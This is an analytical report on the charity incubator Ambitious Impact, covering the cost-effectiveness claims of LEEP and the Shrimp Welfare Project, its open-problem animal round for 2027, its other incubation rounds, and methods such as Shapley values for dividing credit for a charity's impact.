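Founders Pledge, which recommends LEEP to its members, gives a simpler figure, the cost of preventing one child's lead exposure. In March 2023 AIM reported Founders Pledge's estimate as $1 "in expectation". By August, Founders Pledge's *Lead Exposure Elimination Project* gave the figure as $1.66. An estimate in expectation accounts for the chance of failure. For example, a $300,000 programme with a 50% chance of protecting 400,000 children protects 200,000 in expectation, at $1.50 each. LEEP's own figures for Malawi work out at about $2.70 per child.

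LEEP's costs per protected child are not comparable across its models because the estimated benefit per child differs. In the Malawi model, protecting a child averts about 0.2 DALY-equivalents. LEEP's larger 2024 model, which covers 13 countries, predicts that LEEP will avert 900,000 DALY-equivalents by protecting 46.6 million people from lead paint in their childhood homes, or about 0.02 each. The new model probably includes many children whose exposure would have been slight, and it runs to 2100, so discounting reduces more of the benefits. The cost per DALY-equivalent nevertheless fell to $4.49, with a 90% interval from $0.78 to $12.93.

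LEEP described the 2024 model as "mostly predictive" and based the interval on its team's judgement of how uncertain each input was. The headline figure on its website, more than 100 million children protected over 35 years by its first 40 programmes, is also a forecast. By February 2026, LEEP's repeat tests in Malawi and Pakistan supported an estimate of about 8.5 million.

### Would it have happened anyway?

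LEEP chose eight years for Malawi because it knew of nobody else working on lead paint there and the Bureau had indicated that it would not act without evidence of a problem. Those are good reasons to expect some delay, but they do not show how long it would have been. The evidence that persuaded the Bureau came from laboratory tests of 23 cans of paint. IPEN, a university or a journalist could have gathered the same evidence at any time, although nobody had.

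In some other countries, people were already pushing for regulation. Madagascar's environment ministry had been arguing for a lead paint law since 2018, and LEEP reported that the ministry was preparing to draft one when the two first made contact. LEEP's tests may have sped the law up or made officials more willing to enforce it, but a claim that they brought it forward by eight years would be hard to defend. Nigeria introduced enforceable limits in March 2024 after advocacy by SRADev Nigeria, a local partner that LEEP's *2024 in Review* (2025) credits.

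Governments also do much of the work. In Malawi, the Bureau built up its laboratory and strengthened its audits, and LEEP's model includes the Bureau's costs at a discount. The model leaves out what LEEP's donors and staff might otherwise have achieved, and LEEP acknowledges that this may make its estimates too favourable.

International interest in lead has grown since 2020, partly because of LEEP. The Partnership for a Lead-Free Future, an international coalition, now supports national efforts, and UNICEF has a $1.6 billion plan to end childhood lead poisoning by 2040. According to the Center for Global Development, the partnership's first progress report listed new lead paint regulations in Liberia, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Cambodia. Cambodia was not among the countries where LEEP had a programme at the end of 2025. If many more countries regulate lead paint without LEEP over the next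 few years, eight years will look too long, at least for the countries LEEP entered most recently.

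## The Shrimp Welfare Project and the move from set ideas to open problems

LEEP could adopt a remedy that had already worked elsewhere, because many countries had limited lead in paint. When AIM recommended a charity for farmed shrimps in 2021, nobody had tested a comparable remedy. The Shrimp Welfare Project, launched that September, now expects to help billions of shrimps a year, mostly through an intervention that AIM had not proposed. AIM has drawn on that experience to plan a February 2027 round of its programme in which most founders will start with an open problem and no chosen solution.

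### What the founders were given

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Why we want to start a shrimp welfare charity (founders needed)* set out AIM's case. Farmers raised over 250 billion shrimps a year, almost four times the number of farmed land animals, and hardly anyone worked on their welfare. AIM recommended a charity that would help farmers keep enough oxygen in their ponds, perhaps by subsidising aeration equipment, if the farmers agreed to limit how many shrimps they kept in each pond. AIM favoured Vietnam, where an aquaculture expert and a contact in the agriculture ministry had told it that poor water quality was a common problem.

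The cost-effectiveness model relied on several guesses. AIM rated a farmed shrimp's life at about -37 on a scale from -100 to 100, and estimated that better oxygen levels would add about 20 points. It put the chance that shrimps are sentient at 12% and the charity's chance of success at 50%. Because researchers had reached no consensus, it provisionally assumed that a shrimp matters as much as a chicken. It also assumed that farmers with better water would keep 25% more shrimps. AIM estimated that each dollar would help about 450 shrimps and add 160 welfare points. The estimate of welfare points fell to 36 once AIM counted what the founders and the money could have achieved elsewhere.

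AIM told readers not to take the model literally. It also expected the best intervention to depend on what was learned on the ground, so the charity's first job would be to talk to farmers. This was a set idea, but a much looser one than AIM usually offered in health.

### From pond water to stunners

Neither founder had worked in animal welfare. Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla had spent 15 years in investment banking and private equity, and Aaron Boddy had been a business analyst in Britain's National Health Service. They wrote their plans and budget during the programme in August 2021 and received a $100,000 seed grant in September. According to Shrimp Welfare Project, they changed the plan that same month after talking to experts, and decided to work with the companies that buy shrimps as well as with farmers. Many shrimps are farmed in Asia and Latin America and eaten in Europe or the United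 States, so a European importer or supermarket can put pressure on those farms.

The team also checked AIM's premise by collecting data on 20 farms in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh over nine days in December 2021. Shrimp Welfare Project reported that water quality was better than expected, apart from acidity and ammonia, and that stocking densities were lower than expected. Technicians, mostly from feed companies, were already testing the water regularly. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions, but it suggested that a charity focused on pond water might have less to fix than AIM thought.

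In its first two years the charity also ran a pilot in India to see whether farmers could make money at lower stocking densities, surveyed consumers, studied the market for shrimp substitutes, and gave farmers free advice over WhatsApp. It had planned to make the same requests of every farm, but it said this stopped making sense after a year or so. Intensive farms would not accept lower densities, and consistently high water quality was the wrong request for ponds that farmers barely manage.

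The charity also had little leverage over companies, because few shoppers were likely to boycott a supermarket over shrimps. Campaigns against cages for hens had succeeded with a request that was simple to explain, so the team looked for something similar. It considered two:

- **Ending eyestalk ablation.** Hatcheries cut or crush an eyestalk of breeding females to make them spawn. This affects only a tiny share of shrimps.
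- **Stunning before slaughter.** Most farmed shrimps die in ice slurry or suffocate in air, which can take many minutes. An electrical stunner is supposed to make them unconscious within a second or two, so that they die in the ice without feeling it.

The founders chose stunning and offered to buy the machines. Each cost about $65,000, and a producer could have one free if it agreed to stun at least 100 million shrimps a year. Shrimp Welfare Project reasoned that a retailer would be more receptive to a request that came with the equipment needed to meet it. The founders also thought that effective altruist donors would pay for industry equipment once they saw the cost per shrimp, though other donors might find this strange. In one early agreement, a company in Honduras promised to stun 1,800 tonnes a year, or about 125 million shrimps.

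The charity has kept working with farmers, and now removes sludge from the bottom of Indian ponds for those who agree to keep fewer shrimps. In 2021 AIM had picked poor water and crowding as the two problems to tackle, but the team found this way of tackling them only after scoping work in the field.

### What the charity claims

By late 2023 the charity had signed four agreements, covering about a billion shrimps a year. It now has 37, with producers in nine countries. When AIM advertised its 2027 round, it wrote that the charity's work "currently causes" 6.5 billion shrimps a year to suffer less as they die.

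The charity's own estimate is more careful. Shrimp Welfare Project's *(Shr)Impact* estimates that the machines will stun 6.4 billion shrimps a year once all those promised are running, though its figures for individual countries add up to 6.5 billion. Only 22 machines are installed, and they are expected to stun 4.1 billion shrimps a year. That figure is the volume producers have promised to stun, and the charity is still building the monitoring to show how much they do stun.

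The shrimp industry measures its output by weight, so the charity has to convert tonnes into animals. The agreements cover 89,773 tonnes, or 6.4 billion shrimps at 14 grams each. The charity gives a range of 4.5 to 9 billion, which corresponds to shrimps of 20 grams and 10 grams. The range therefore seems to reflect only uncertainty about the size of the shrimps. It makes no allowance for producers who leave the stunning machine idle. In 2023 the charity said it had no good basis for such an allowance, and that producers would be reluctant to mislead their buyers. It has since added harvest forms with photographs, data from the machines and field visits.

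The charity estimates that about 440 billion shrimps are farmed worldwide each year, so its 37 agreements together cover about 1.5% of them. Rethink Priorities' *The shrimp welfare landscape (1/2)* says the charity has agreements with producers responsible for about 10% of global production, but that figure probably counts everything those companies produce, including shrimps that aren't stunned. The charity hopes that by 2030, after it has supplied at least 50 machines, stunning will become normal and producers will start buying their own.

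There is some sign that producers value the machines. SeafoodSource's *UK nonprofit ensuring viability of shrimp welfare commitments through electrical stunner agreements* reports that the head of Seajoy, a Central American company producing 13,000 tonnes a year, said stunned shrimps had better texture and a longer shelf life, and that customers noticed. Seajoy had two machines running and was waiting for a third from the charity. If the benefits are that clear, a company that size could presumably have bought the third one itself. It is hard to know whether the industry would pay for the machines as long as they are free.

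Retailers have moved faster, and all 11 major British supermarkets now have dated commitments on shrimp welfare. The charity sensibly leaves these commitments out of its total, because other groups are campaigning too and it is difficult to say who persuaded a retailer. AFP's *La grande distribution appelée à s'engager contre la maltraitance des crevettes d'élevage* describes a campaign by the International Council for Animal Welfare, which has pressed European retailers on the same two issues since 2023.

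### What the evaluators found

Animal Charity Evaluators recommended the Shrimp Welfare Project in 2025 for the third year running. The evaluator's *Shrimp Welfare Project* (2025) estimates the good done by each of the charity's two main programmes, partly in suffering-adjusted days. A suffering-adjusted day is roughly a day of intense pain for one animal.

| | Electrical stunners | Sludge removal in India |
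|---|---|---|
| Animals helped per dollar | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Suffering-adjusted days averted per dollar | 48 | 729 |
| Intense pain averted per animal (calculated from the rows above) | about 7 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
| Evaluator's view that the programme works | strongly convinced | moderately convinced |

Stunners are ten times better than sludge removal by number of animals helped, but sludge removal is fifteen times better by suffering prevented, because it improves a shrimp's whole life in the pond and a stunner improves only its death. The charity spends 81% of its programme budget on stunners. Animal Charity Evaluators did not object, because it gave the calculation only moderate weight and had found few studies, all of low quality, showing that sludge removal helps. That judgement is reasonable, but it means that the unit designed to compare animal programmes did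 not determine the choice between these two.

The published ranges make the estimates look more certain than they are. Animal Charity Evaluators says its range for stunners, 43 to 53 days per dollar, is narrow partly because the charity can count the shrimps on its partners' farms, and partly because the evaluator used single figures or narrow ranges for inputs such as how long a machine lasts. In its review, the evaluator still calls the overall uncertainty "very high", mainly because nobody knows how intensely a shrimp suffers. AIM's forecast of 44.6 for Scale Welfare, its fish charity, is similar to the figure for stunners, but Animal Charity Evaluators warns that its 2025 values are not directly comparable with those of other organisations, or with its own from earlier years.

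Whether shrimps feel anything matters even more. According to the review, Rethink Priorities found too little research to settle this. If AIM's 2021 model multiplied the benefit by the 12% chance of sentience, as such models usually do, an analyst who put the chance at 50% would get an estimate about four times as high from the same facts about ponds. Dropping the assumption that a shrimp matters as much as a chicken could lower the estimate a lot.

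Animal Charity Evaluators also considered whether stunning works, and saw a small risk that it could increase suffering, most likely because farm staff use the machine badly. A University of Stirling laboratory study, not yet peer-reviewed, found that stunning followed by ice slurry was the most humane way to kill shrimps, according to Shrimp Welfare Project's *What is Humane Slaughter for Shrimp?*. Researchers in Gothenburg found that Norway lobsters flipped their tails violently when shocked, and did so less after painkillers (Discover Magazine's *Painkillers Change How Lobsters React to Shock*). They were not testing a commercial stunner, which is meant to work before the animal can react. But the result suggests that a shock too weak to stun a crustacean may hurt it, so it is important that farm staff use the machine correctly.

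### A comparison with fish

AIM had already launched Fish Welfare Initiative through its 2019 programme, which works with farmers, companies and governments. AIM described the charity's approach as similar to the one it wanted for shrimps. By the end of 2022 the charity had a team of 20, had moved 89 farms to higher welfare standards and had helped an estimated 1.14 million fish. Charity Entrepreneurship reported the team's own estimate of 1.3 fish helped per dollar, compared with 625 shrimps per dollar for the Shrimp Welfare Project.

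Most of that gap comes from the difference in method. Fish Welfare Initiative had to persuade farms one at a time, whereas one stunner covers more than 100 million shrimps a year. But a fish that spends months in better water probably gains far more than a shrimp that loses consciousness a few minutes sooner, so the difference in benefit must be much smaller than 480 to one.

AIM was pleased enough with these results to plan a similar charity for the Philippines in 2023. By the time it proposed another for East Asia, Fish Welfare Initiative had helped nearly 2 million fish. In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Research Report*, AIM gave the new charity something already close to an open problem. It identified the problem as poor water and crowding on fish farms, but called this its "best guess" and said it had found the research difficult.

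### The round for February 2027

AIM has now made open problems the main offer for a whole cohort, which will work only on animals. Aaron Boddy is helping to design and run it. AIM's researchers are assessing more than 100 problems. AIM lists five factors:

- how many animals a solution could help, and by how much
- whether the economics allow a cheap intervention
- how strong the underlying evidence is
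- who would support or oppose a change, and whether the market is formal and governments enforce its rules
- whether the researchers can already see several plausible solutions

In the standard process, researchers would then choose one solution, model its cost-effectiveness and pick a country. With open problems, the founders will do most of that. One of AIM's examples is the killing of day-old male chicks by Asia's largest egg producers. European producers are adopting technology that identifies a chick's sex before it hatches, but somebody has to work out how to get Asian producers to use it. Another is honeybees, with no intervention specified. AIM will still offer some set ideas to founders who prefer them.

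The programme runs for nine weeks from 1 February 2027, followed by three months of exploration. At the end of the nine weeks, founders will submit a plan for meeting people in the industry and testing possible solutions, rather than a seed proposal. During the exploration, AIM will keep paying their stipends and cover costs such as flights and contractors. Founders will submit seed proposals in July, or earlier if they are ready. After the usual two weeks in London, founders can also spend time in San Francisco, where AIM wants them to try their ideas on funders and leading thinkers in the movement while it is still easy to change course.

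The programme also pays better. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare* lists a usual stipend of $2,000 to $5,000 a month, or up to $10,000 for people with higher needs, such as those with dependants. AIM admits that its old norms on stipends and founders' salaries made it hard for such people to start charities. For a cohort of twelve on the usual stipend, the extra three months would cost $72,000 to $180,000 before travel and other expenses, so AIM is spending roughly one more seed grant to let the whole cohort explore.

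AIM says it made the change partly because animal welfare has far fewer well-tested interventions than global health, and existing groups are already pursuing the best of them, such as campaigns against cages. It compares the new approach to commercial start-ups, whose founders and investors care more about finding a large problem that someone will pay to solve than about starting with a solution. It also suspects that its set ideas have put off talented people who most enjoy finding the solution themselves.

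Shortages of talent and mid-stage funding used to limit AIM to two to four animal charities a year. AIM now reports more strong applicants who want to work on animal welfare, and says that the EA Animal Welfare Fund was allocated more money in six months than in the previous six years.

A start-up's customers pay for what helps them, so their willingness to pay is a fair test of its product. The test is less reliable for animal charities, because animals can't pay and the people who do pay may want something else. Retailers wanted stunned shrimps, but donors paid for the stunning machines. Nobody in the industry was offering to pay for cleaner ponds, which Animal Charity Evaluators estimated would prevent far more suffering per dollar than stunning. Choosing problems by willingness to pay could steer founders towards changes that the industry finds convenient.

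### What the change concedes

AIM's original method assumes that researchers can find a good intervention through desk research and that founders can then carry it out. The Shrimp Welfare Project's history supports only part of this assumption. Hundreds of hours of research led AIM to a neglected group of animals that outside evaluators now take seriously, and finding that group was probably the harder and more valuable step. But the founders had to find the main intervention themselves. AIM now accepts that founders may need to do this in fields with few tested interventions, which include much of AI safety.

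AIM also concedes that its timetable can be too short. It says the exploration phase will spare founders from writing a premature proposal that bears little resemblance to their eventual plan. That is close to what happened in 2021, when Zorrilla and Boddy changed their plan in the month they received their grant. But they took about a year to settle on stunners, and founders in the new round will have five months between the start of training and the seed proposal deadline, so some will probably still be unsure of their plan in July.

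One success is also weak evidence for a new method. Healthier Hens came out of the same 2021 programme, and its founders explored too after their feed trial failed, but they found nothing good enough and closed. If AIM had counted both as open problems, its record would be one large success and one failure. That may be a good result, given how much the shrimp charity might achieve, but two cases are too few to show how often exploration succeeds.

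Donors to the round will have to rely more on the founders. In a normal round they can read AIM's full report on the intervention, even if few have time to check it. In July 2027 they will often be judging a solution that the team devised, after three months of testing. AIM could help by publishing what each team tried and rejected, which would also show whether three months was enough. AIM has no results yet, since applications closed on 13 September 2026 and it will not make offers until 14 December.

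## The same format applied to companies, fundraising groups and biosecurity

The 2027 animal round will change how founders get their ideas, but it will still produce animal charities, which AIM has launched since 2019. AIM has also used its format outside health and animals, running rounds for fundraising groups and commercial companies and planning one for organisations that would improve philanthropy. In 2023 it offered founders two ideas from a research round on biosecurity (preventing and preparing for dangerous outbreaks, natural or man-made).

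### Fundraising groups

In 2024 AIM and Giving What We Can ran a round for "effective giving initiatives", groups that persuade people in a particular place to donate and then pass the money to highly effective charities. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Effective Giving Incubation* named three groups as models, with the amount each had moved: the Dutch group Doneer Effectief ($1.4 million), the German group Effektiv Spenden ($35 million) and Giving What We Can ($330 million). AIM expected new groups to start faster and fail less often if they used what these three had learned.

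Most of the format stayed the same, and participants did not need any fundraising experience. The research was different because every team would do roughly the same thing, and the main choice was where to do it. AIM estimated what a new group could raise in each country from the sums that existing groups had raised and measures such as population and GDP. It also judged how receptive each country would be, using a world ranking of generosity, the size of the local effective altruism community and interviews. Giving What We Can promised to mentor the groups after the programme.

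A reader asked whether Ireland came first in the ranking because the profits of foreign companies inflate its GDP. None of the five groups that launched works in Ireland. They are Ellis Impact in New York, Benefficienza in Italy, Effectief Geven in Belgium, Impactful Giving in India, and Mieux Donner in France and French-speaking Switzerland. AIM had invited applicants to argue for countries not on its list, and the choice of countries probably depended at least as much on who applied as on the ranking.

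AIM's trustees called the round worthwhile but did not expect any of the five to become one of the "unicorns" they hope for from each cohort. They said AIM had always meant it as a one-off pilot (Charity Entrepreneurship), so the decision not to repeat it is not a sign of failure. The trustees' low expectations are better evidence of how the round went. A new group that did as well as Doneer Effectief would have raised less than the $2 million that Savoie thinks a single new charity needs in years two to five.

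Fundraising groups should be easier to assess than most charities, since anyone can count the donations and then ask how many donors would have given anyway. The trustees did not report how much the five groups had raised, though in the same document they estimated that AIM's training for grantmakers had produced about $3 million in extra value.

### Companies whose founders pledge their gains

In March 2024 AIM began recruiting for Founding to Give, a programme for people who wanted to start a company and donate much of what they made from selling it. AIM's staff explained that the number of charities they could found each year was clearly capped (AIM). Companies raise money from investors, so they would not compete with charities for scarce donations, and successful founders could later help fund the charities in their middle years.

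For companies, AIM still matched co-founders but no longer gave them a researched idea. According to the listing *Founding to Give program*, applicants didn't need a team or an idea, and participants spent twelve weeks testing ideas, finding a co-founder and looking for early signs of demand. AIM wanted each team to leave ready to pitch to established accelerators and investors, in place of the Seed Network. It took no shares in the companies, but founders pledged at least half of whatever they personally earned above $1 million from a sale, so a founder who made $3 million would owe at least $1 million.

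AIM forecast that founders would donate an average of $1 million a year each, with a median of only $130,000 and a 95th percentile of $3.7 million. The average therefore depended on a few very large successes. The 38 founders AIM eventually accepted would donate $38 million a year in total if each gave the average, but less than $5 million if each gave the median.

Several readers who admired AIM's charity work doubted this plan. One could not see what AIM would add, since start-up founders already have plenty of help. A member of AIM's team replied that the main benefit was finding a co-founder, because hardly anyone could sift thousands of applications alone and then spend four or five weeks working with the best 15 or so. Others were sceptical of a forecast that 40% of the companies would get into Y Combinator.

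The first cohort ran from January to April 2025 and launched 11 companies, more than AIM had expected. At least eight of them were building products on AI, including one to detect fraud in American health insurance and another to speed up planning approvals for property developers. A second cohort brought the total to 24 companies, from more than 3,000 applications. AIM was impressed with the founders, many of whom had started companies before. It reported that several had gone on to Y Combinator, Techstars and similar accelerators, but did not say how many. To meet the 40% forecast, about ten companies would have had to get into Y Combinator alone.

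Pairing co-founders seems to have worked less well for companies than it does for charities. If 38 people started 24 companies, at least ten of them had only one founder from the programme. Some of these founders may have found partners elsewhere, but matching co-founders was supposed to be AIM's main contribution.

In June 2026, AIM announced that it would not run another round of Founding to Give "at this time" (Baas, T.K. and Ambitious Impact, 2026, *AIM's Founding to Give Program*). The trustees had thought AIM would most likely spin the programme off as an independent organisation, but AIM is instead looking for other people to run versions of it. According to the post, the best versions would take AIM far from its work on nonprofits and would need different founders, contacts and methods. Two years is too short for most start-ups to be sold, so AIM decided before it could learn how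 much the founders would give.

AIM described three kinds of programme that it thinks would work better. One would focus on a single industry and region, such as healthcare in India, where a company can make money by doing good. For example, preventing a patient's return to hospital is profitable in a country where most people have health insurance. AIM expects a narrower programme to match co-founders better than its own broad one did and to have stronger connections to customers and investors.

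Another would aim purely at large donations. AIM thinks it would have to launch hundreds of companies a year, probably from San Francisco, and accept only founders well suited to building companies at the frontier of AI. Such founders tend to have valuable alternatives, so an incubator can claim less credit for them. AI has also changed how people build and value software so quickly that AIM now considers the returns even more uncertain than it did in 2024.

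AIM itself plans to pursue only the last kind. Some ideas, such as technology that improves animals' lives and saves farmers money, could cover their own costs without growing large enough to interest investors. AIM will look for these in its ordinary research rounds and hold them to the same standard as charities, because they would need donations to start. A reader had criticised AIM in 2024 for ignoring such ideas.

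### Biosecurity

AIM came closest to catastrophic risks in its 2022 research on "health security", which covered pandemics, drug-resistant infections and accidents or attacks involving engineered germs. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas* (2023), most of AIM's staff thought it worthwhile to prevent human extinction. But they doubted that anyone could identify the biggest future risks by reasoning about technologies that do not exist yet, or that an organisation would succeed without a clear way to measure its results. AIM therefore looked for charities in a "sweet spot", which would measurably improve health within a few years and also make a global catastrophe less likely.

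The researchers had much less data than usual. They consulted more experts, and at more stages. They also mapped ways to prevent or contain a pandemic and looked for gaps, whereas AIM normally starts with a long list of ideas and narrows it down. They modelled lives saved over the next 50 years, assuming that measures which save many lives would usually also help against the worst pandemics. They thought they had ranked the ideas fairly well, but admitted that this impression was not strong evidence.

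About 150 interventions and 30 technologies were narrowed to six shortlisted ideas and then to two recommendations. The first was a charity to persuade governments to pay for new antibiotics by subscription. A company would receive a fixed fee for making a drug available, however little of it doctors used. Doctors try to keep these drugs in reserve, so sales alone do not repay the cost of developing them. The second was a charity to promote academic guidelines on "dual-use" research, meaning work that could do great harm through accident or misuse, such as experiments on dangerous viruses.

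AIM acknowledged that neither idea was an ideal fit. The antibiotics idea had clear health benefits but required policy changes around the world. The guidelines were mainly a way to prevent a catastrophe, although AIM hoped the charity could measure its progress along the way. AIM tries not to combine an unusual cause with an unusual method, since each adds ways to fail. It was also very keen on developing rapid tests and protective equipment, but was not sure it was the right organisation to start that work.

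AIM offered both recommended ideas to the founders in its July–August 2023 programme. The antibiotics idea led to the Alliance for Reducing Microbial Resistance (ARMoR), which once had two full-time staff, one part-time and four volunteers. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Alliance for Reducing Microbial Resistance* page gives the charity's own estimate of $220 per DALY averted, compared with $90 from AIM and $104 from the Center for Global Development, and describes any such figure as speculative. The estimates differ by a factor of about two and a half, which is fairly close for a policy charity, but they may not be independent. AIM's 2023 estimate of $100 to $150 per DALY was for government spending on the new payments (Charity Entrepreneurship), so it is weak evidence of how much good a dollar given to the charity would do.

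Probably nobody has launched the dual-use charity, since AIM was still advertising for founders in March 2026, three years after first offering the idea. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Preventing pandemic risks from dual-use research* calls for a respected scientist, such as a virologist or biosafety expert, and a senior policy professional who has worked on biosecurity or global health. The experts AIM consulted considered years of experience and credible partnerships essential, because scientists and officials are sceptical of outsiders. Founders would also have to avoid drawing attention to dangerous information.

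AIM chooses an ordinary cohort mostly for general ability, so the cohort is unlikely to contain both kinds of people that team needs, and even less likely to contain two who want to work together.

In 2023 AIM thought it probably would not choose another field that overlapped with existential risk in the near future, because it first wanted to see how these charities did. If the dual-use charity never started, AIM learned that founders for it were hard to find, but not whether the charity would have worked. AIM cannot learn this from ARMoR's results either, because it chose ARMoR's idea mainly for the effect on ordinary health.

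### Organisations to improve philanthropy

AIM announced a third round for 2026 in *Want to start a Philanthropic Organization?* (2025). It hoped to launch three to five organisations, which might advise wealthy donors, train grantmakers or run new funds. Savoie led the search for ideas, and AIM planned to test some in practice before recommending any. Applicants could bring their own ideas, though AIM said it would accept few.

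The September 2025 announcement still described strong generalists as suitable founders. By February 2026 AIM was asking for people who had advised rich donors, managed philanthropic funds, evaluated charities or given tax advice, although it expected nobody to meet most of its criteria. It also expected many of the best candidates to come through personal referrals (Charity Entrepreneurship). AIM was still exploring ideas, including a fund for women's health and a group that would encourage people to leave money to effective charities in their wills.

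The programme was due to run in June and July 2026. It is unclear how many organisations, if any, came out of it, so the round is evidence only of how AIM thought the format needed to change.

### Which ingredients mattered

Founding to Give shows that people will start organisations without a researched idea. Two cohorts produced 24 companies, more than the charity programme usually launches in two years. Investors and customers will decide which of those companies survive, but the people a charity serves rarely pay for it, so without research its donors would have little reason to think it does much good. Still, research was not enough to get the dual-use charity started, though AIM had chosen the idea from nearly 200.

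How easily people find co-founders depends on who else is in the cohort. Pairing was probably easiest in the fundraising round, where everyone wanted to do the same job. In Founding to Give, people with very different business interests had to find partners among about twenty others, and many seem not to have found one. AIM has long suspected that rounds with a tighter focus would produce more leading charities. The animal round will be a better test of this than the fundraising round, whose groups had limited room to grow.

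A shortage of seed money does not seem to explain the disappointments. AIM offered its usual grants for the biosecurity ideas, and the companies could approach investors with far more to spend than AIM's donors. AIM gave other reasons for ending Founding to Give and asked for rare founders, not more funding, for the dual-use charity. These rounds provide little evidence about funding after the first year, when AIM's charities usually struggle.

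The rounds differed most consistently in whether someone involved already knew the field and its people. Giving What We Can brought that knowledge to the fundraising round, which produced five groups as planned. AIM lacked it for companies, and its dual-use charity idea needed founders who already had it. By February 2026 AIM was looking for such knowledge in candidates for the philanthropy round, and Aaron Boddy brings it to the animal round. An AI governance incubator would have the same difficulty as the dual-use idea wherever a charity's success depends on founders whom officials and AI developers already trust.

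## How much of a charity's impact to credit to its incubator

AIM supplies the idea, the training and usually the co-founder. The founders then do the work, and donors pay for it. AIM's totals for money raised and people reached therefore depend on all three. To work out what AIM itself added, an analyst has to estimate what the founders and donors would have done without it.

### A formula

It helps to measure everything in one unit. Here a "benchmark dollar" is the good that one dollar does at a charity that donors already consider excellent, such as one of GiveWell's top charities. An incubator's counterfactual impact is then:

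impact = p × (V − F − D) − C

- **V** is the good that the incubated charities do.
- **p** is the chance that they would not have existed without the incubator.
- **F** is the good that the founders would have done in other jobs.
- **D** is the good that the donated money would have done elsewhere.
- **C** is the good that the incubator's own budget would have done elsewhere.

F and D are inside the brackets because, if the founders would have started the same charities without the incubator, both the founders and the money would have gone to those charities anyway.

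An estimate of what would have happened without the incubator has to include how other people would have reacted. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* warns against removing one party and assuming that everyone else would have acted as they did. In its example, a bed net charity commits $1 million to a project, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. The charity can take credit for the good the Gates money does, minus the good it would have done elsewhere. The same subtraction applies when an incubated charity wins a grant from GiveWell.

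In this example, which uses invented numbers, an incubator launches ten charities that spend $20 million over their lifetimes. Each dollar does 1.5 times as much good as it would at a benchmark charity, so V is $30 million. There is an 80% chance that the charities would not have existed without the incubator. The founders would have done $3 million of good in other jobs. The donors would have given their $20 million to charities 0.7 times as good as the benchmark, so D is $14 million. The incubator costs $2.5 million.

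The incubator's impact is 0.8 × (30 − 3 − 14) − 2.5, or $7.9 million. If it claimed all the good its charities did, it would report $12 of good for each dollar it spent, compared with about $4 after allowing for the alternatives. If the chance that the charities would not have existed without it were 40% instead of 80%, its impact would fall to $2.7 million.

The result depends most on what the donors would otherwise have funded:

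| Good done per dollar by the donors' alternative | D | Incubator's impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10 million | $11.1 million |
| 0.7 | $14 million | $7.9 million |
| 1.0 | $20 million | $3.1 million |
| 1.3 | $26 million | −$1.7 million |

The new charities are equally good in every row. In the last row, the donors would otherwise have backed charities almost as good, and the incubator has done slight harm because the small improvement was worth less than the money and talent it used. The incubator breaks even when the alternative does about 1.2 benchmark dollars of good per dollar, 80% as much as the new charities.

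AIM accepts this reasoning. Charity Entrepreneurship wrote that a founder who hires and raises money only among effective altruists has to compare the charity with the work or giving those people would otherwise have done, which sometimes has a very high impact. It also wrote that a charity 1.5 times as good as the Against Malaria Foundation would increase the value of any donation it drew from that foundation by 50%. Savoie argued in a talk that a charity only 1% better than a donor's alternative can still have a massive impact, because so much money is involved. That holds only for very large charities. On the $20 million in the example, a 1% gain is worth $200,000, less than a tenth of the incubator's budget.

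GiveWell's grants give an idea of how large D is in practice, because GiveWell can usually find other programmes that meet its minimum standard. If its 2023 grant to Suvita, rated at 23 times cash, would otherwise have gone to a programme that only just met the minimum of 10, the gain was 13 times cash, a little over half of the rating. By the same calculation, its 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which fell below the usual minimum, would count as a loss, apart from what GiveWell could learn from it.

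### When everyone claims the same charity

Savoie has pointed out another difficulty, which is that several parties can each claim all of a charity's impact. Fortify Health, a flour fortification charity, would not exist without its two founders, so they can claim all of its impact. Both founders thought it would never have started without Charity Science, Savoie's earlier organisation, so Charity Science can claim all of it too. The early donors, who gave on Charity Science's recommendation, have a similar claim.

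He also showed how such claims can mislead donors. If four organisations each spend $500 persuading the same person to donate $1,000, each can report that it raised two dollars for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that the individual claims can all be correct. If three parties are each necessary for a $1 million benefit, each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. Their combined impact is also $1 million, because it is measured against a world in which none of them acted. Adding up the individual impacts is a mistake because each is measured against a different world. On this view, AIM can honestly claim a large share of what its charities achieve, but its claim can't be added to those of the founders and GiveWell.

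The overlap may be smaller in practice. A member of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, replied to Savoie that the organisation rarely claims more than 30% of the impact of a career change. It usually assumes the person would have made the same change anyway, six months to four years later. Fortify Health's founders might likewise have found another adviser, or done something else useful.

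A researcher at Founders Pledge said the organisation had once asked policy groups what share of the credit they deserved for a new law. The groups gave answers such as 40%, and he did not know what that meant. Founders Pledge learned more by asking when the law would have passed without the groups' work. LEEP estimates its effect in Malawi the same way.

### Sharing the credit with the Shapley value

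The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, gives shares that always add up to the total. Imagine the parties joining a project one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the project's value rises when each one joins. A party's Shapley value is its average rise over all the orders. With n parties there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so:

party's share = (1 ÷ n!) × the sum over all orders of (value just after it joins − value just before)

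Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, explains that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the credit so that the shares add up to the total, parties who contribute equally get equal shares, the order in which parties joined makes no difference, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing.

If a charity does $3 million of good but needs its incubator, its founders (counted as a team) and its donor to do any of it, the project is worth nothing until the last of the three joins. Each party joins last in two of the six possible orders, so averaging over the orders credits each with a third, or $1 million. If each party instead claimed its full counterfactual impact of $3 million, the claims would add up to $9 million.

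Now suppose that without the incubator, the founders and the donor could have started a weaker charity worth $1.2 million, and that no other pair could have achieved anything. The figures below, also invented, are in millions of dollars.

| Order of joining | Incubator adds | Founders add | Donor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator, founders, donor | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Incubator, donor, founders | 0 | 3 | 0 |
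| Founders, incubator, donor | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Founders, donor, incubator | 1.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Donor, incubator, founders | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Donor, founders, incubator | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.6** | **1.2** | **1.2** |

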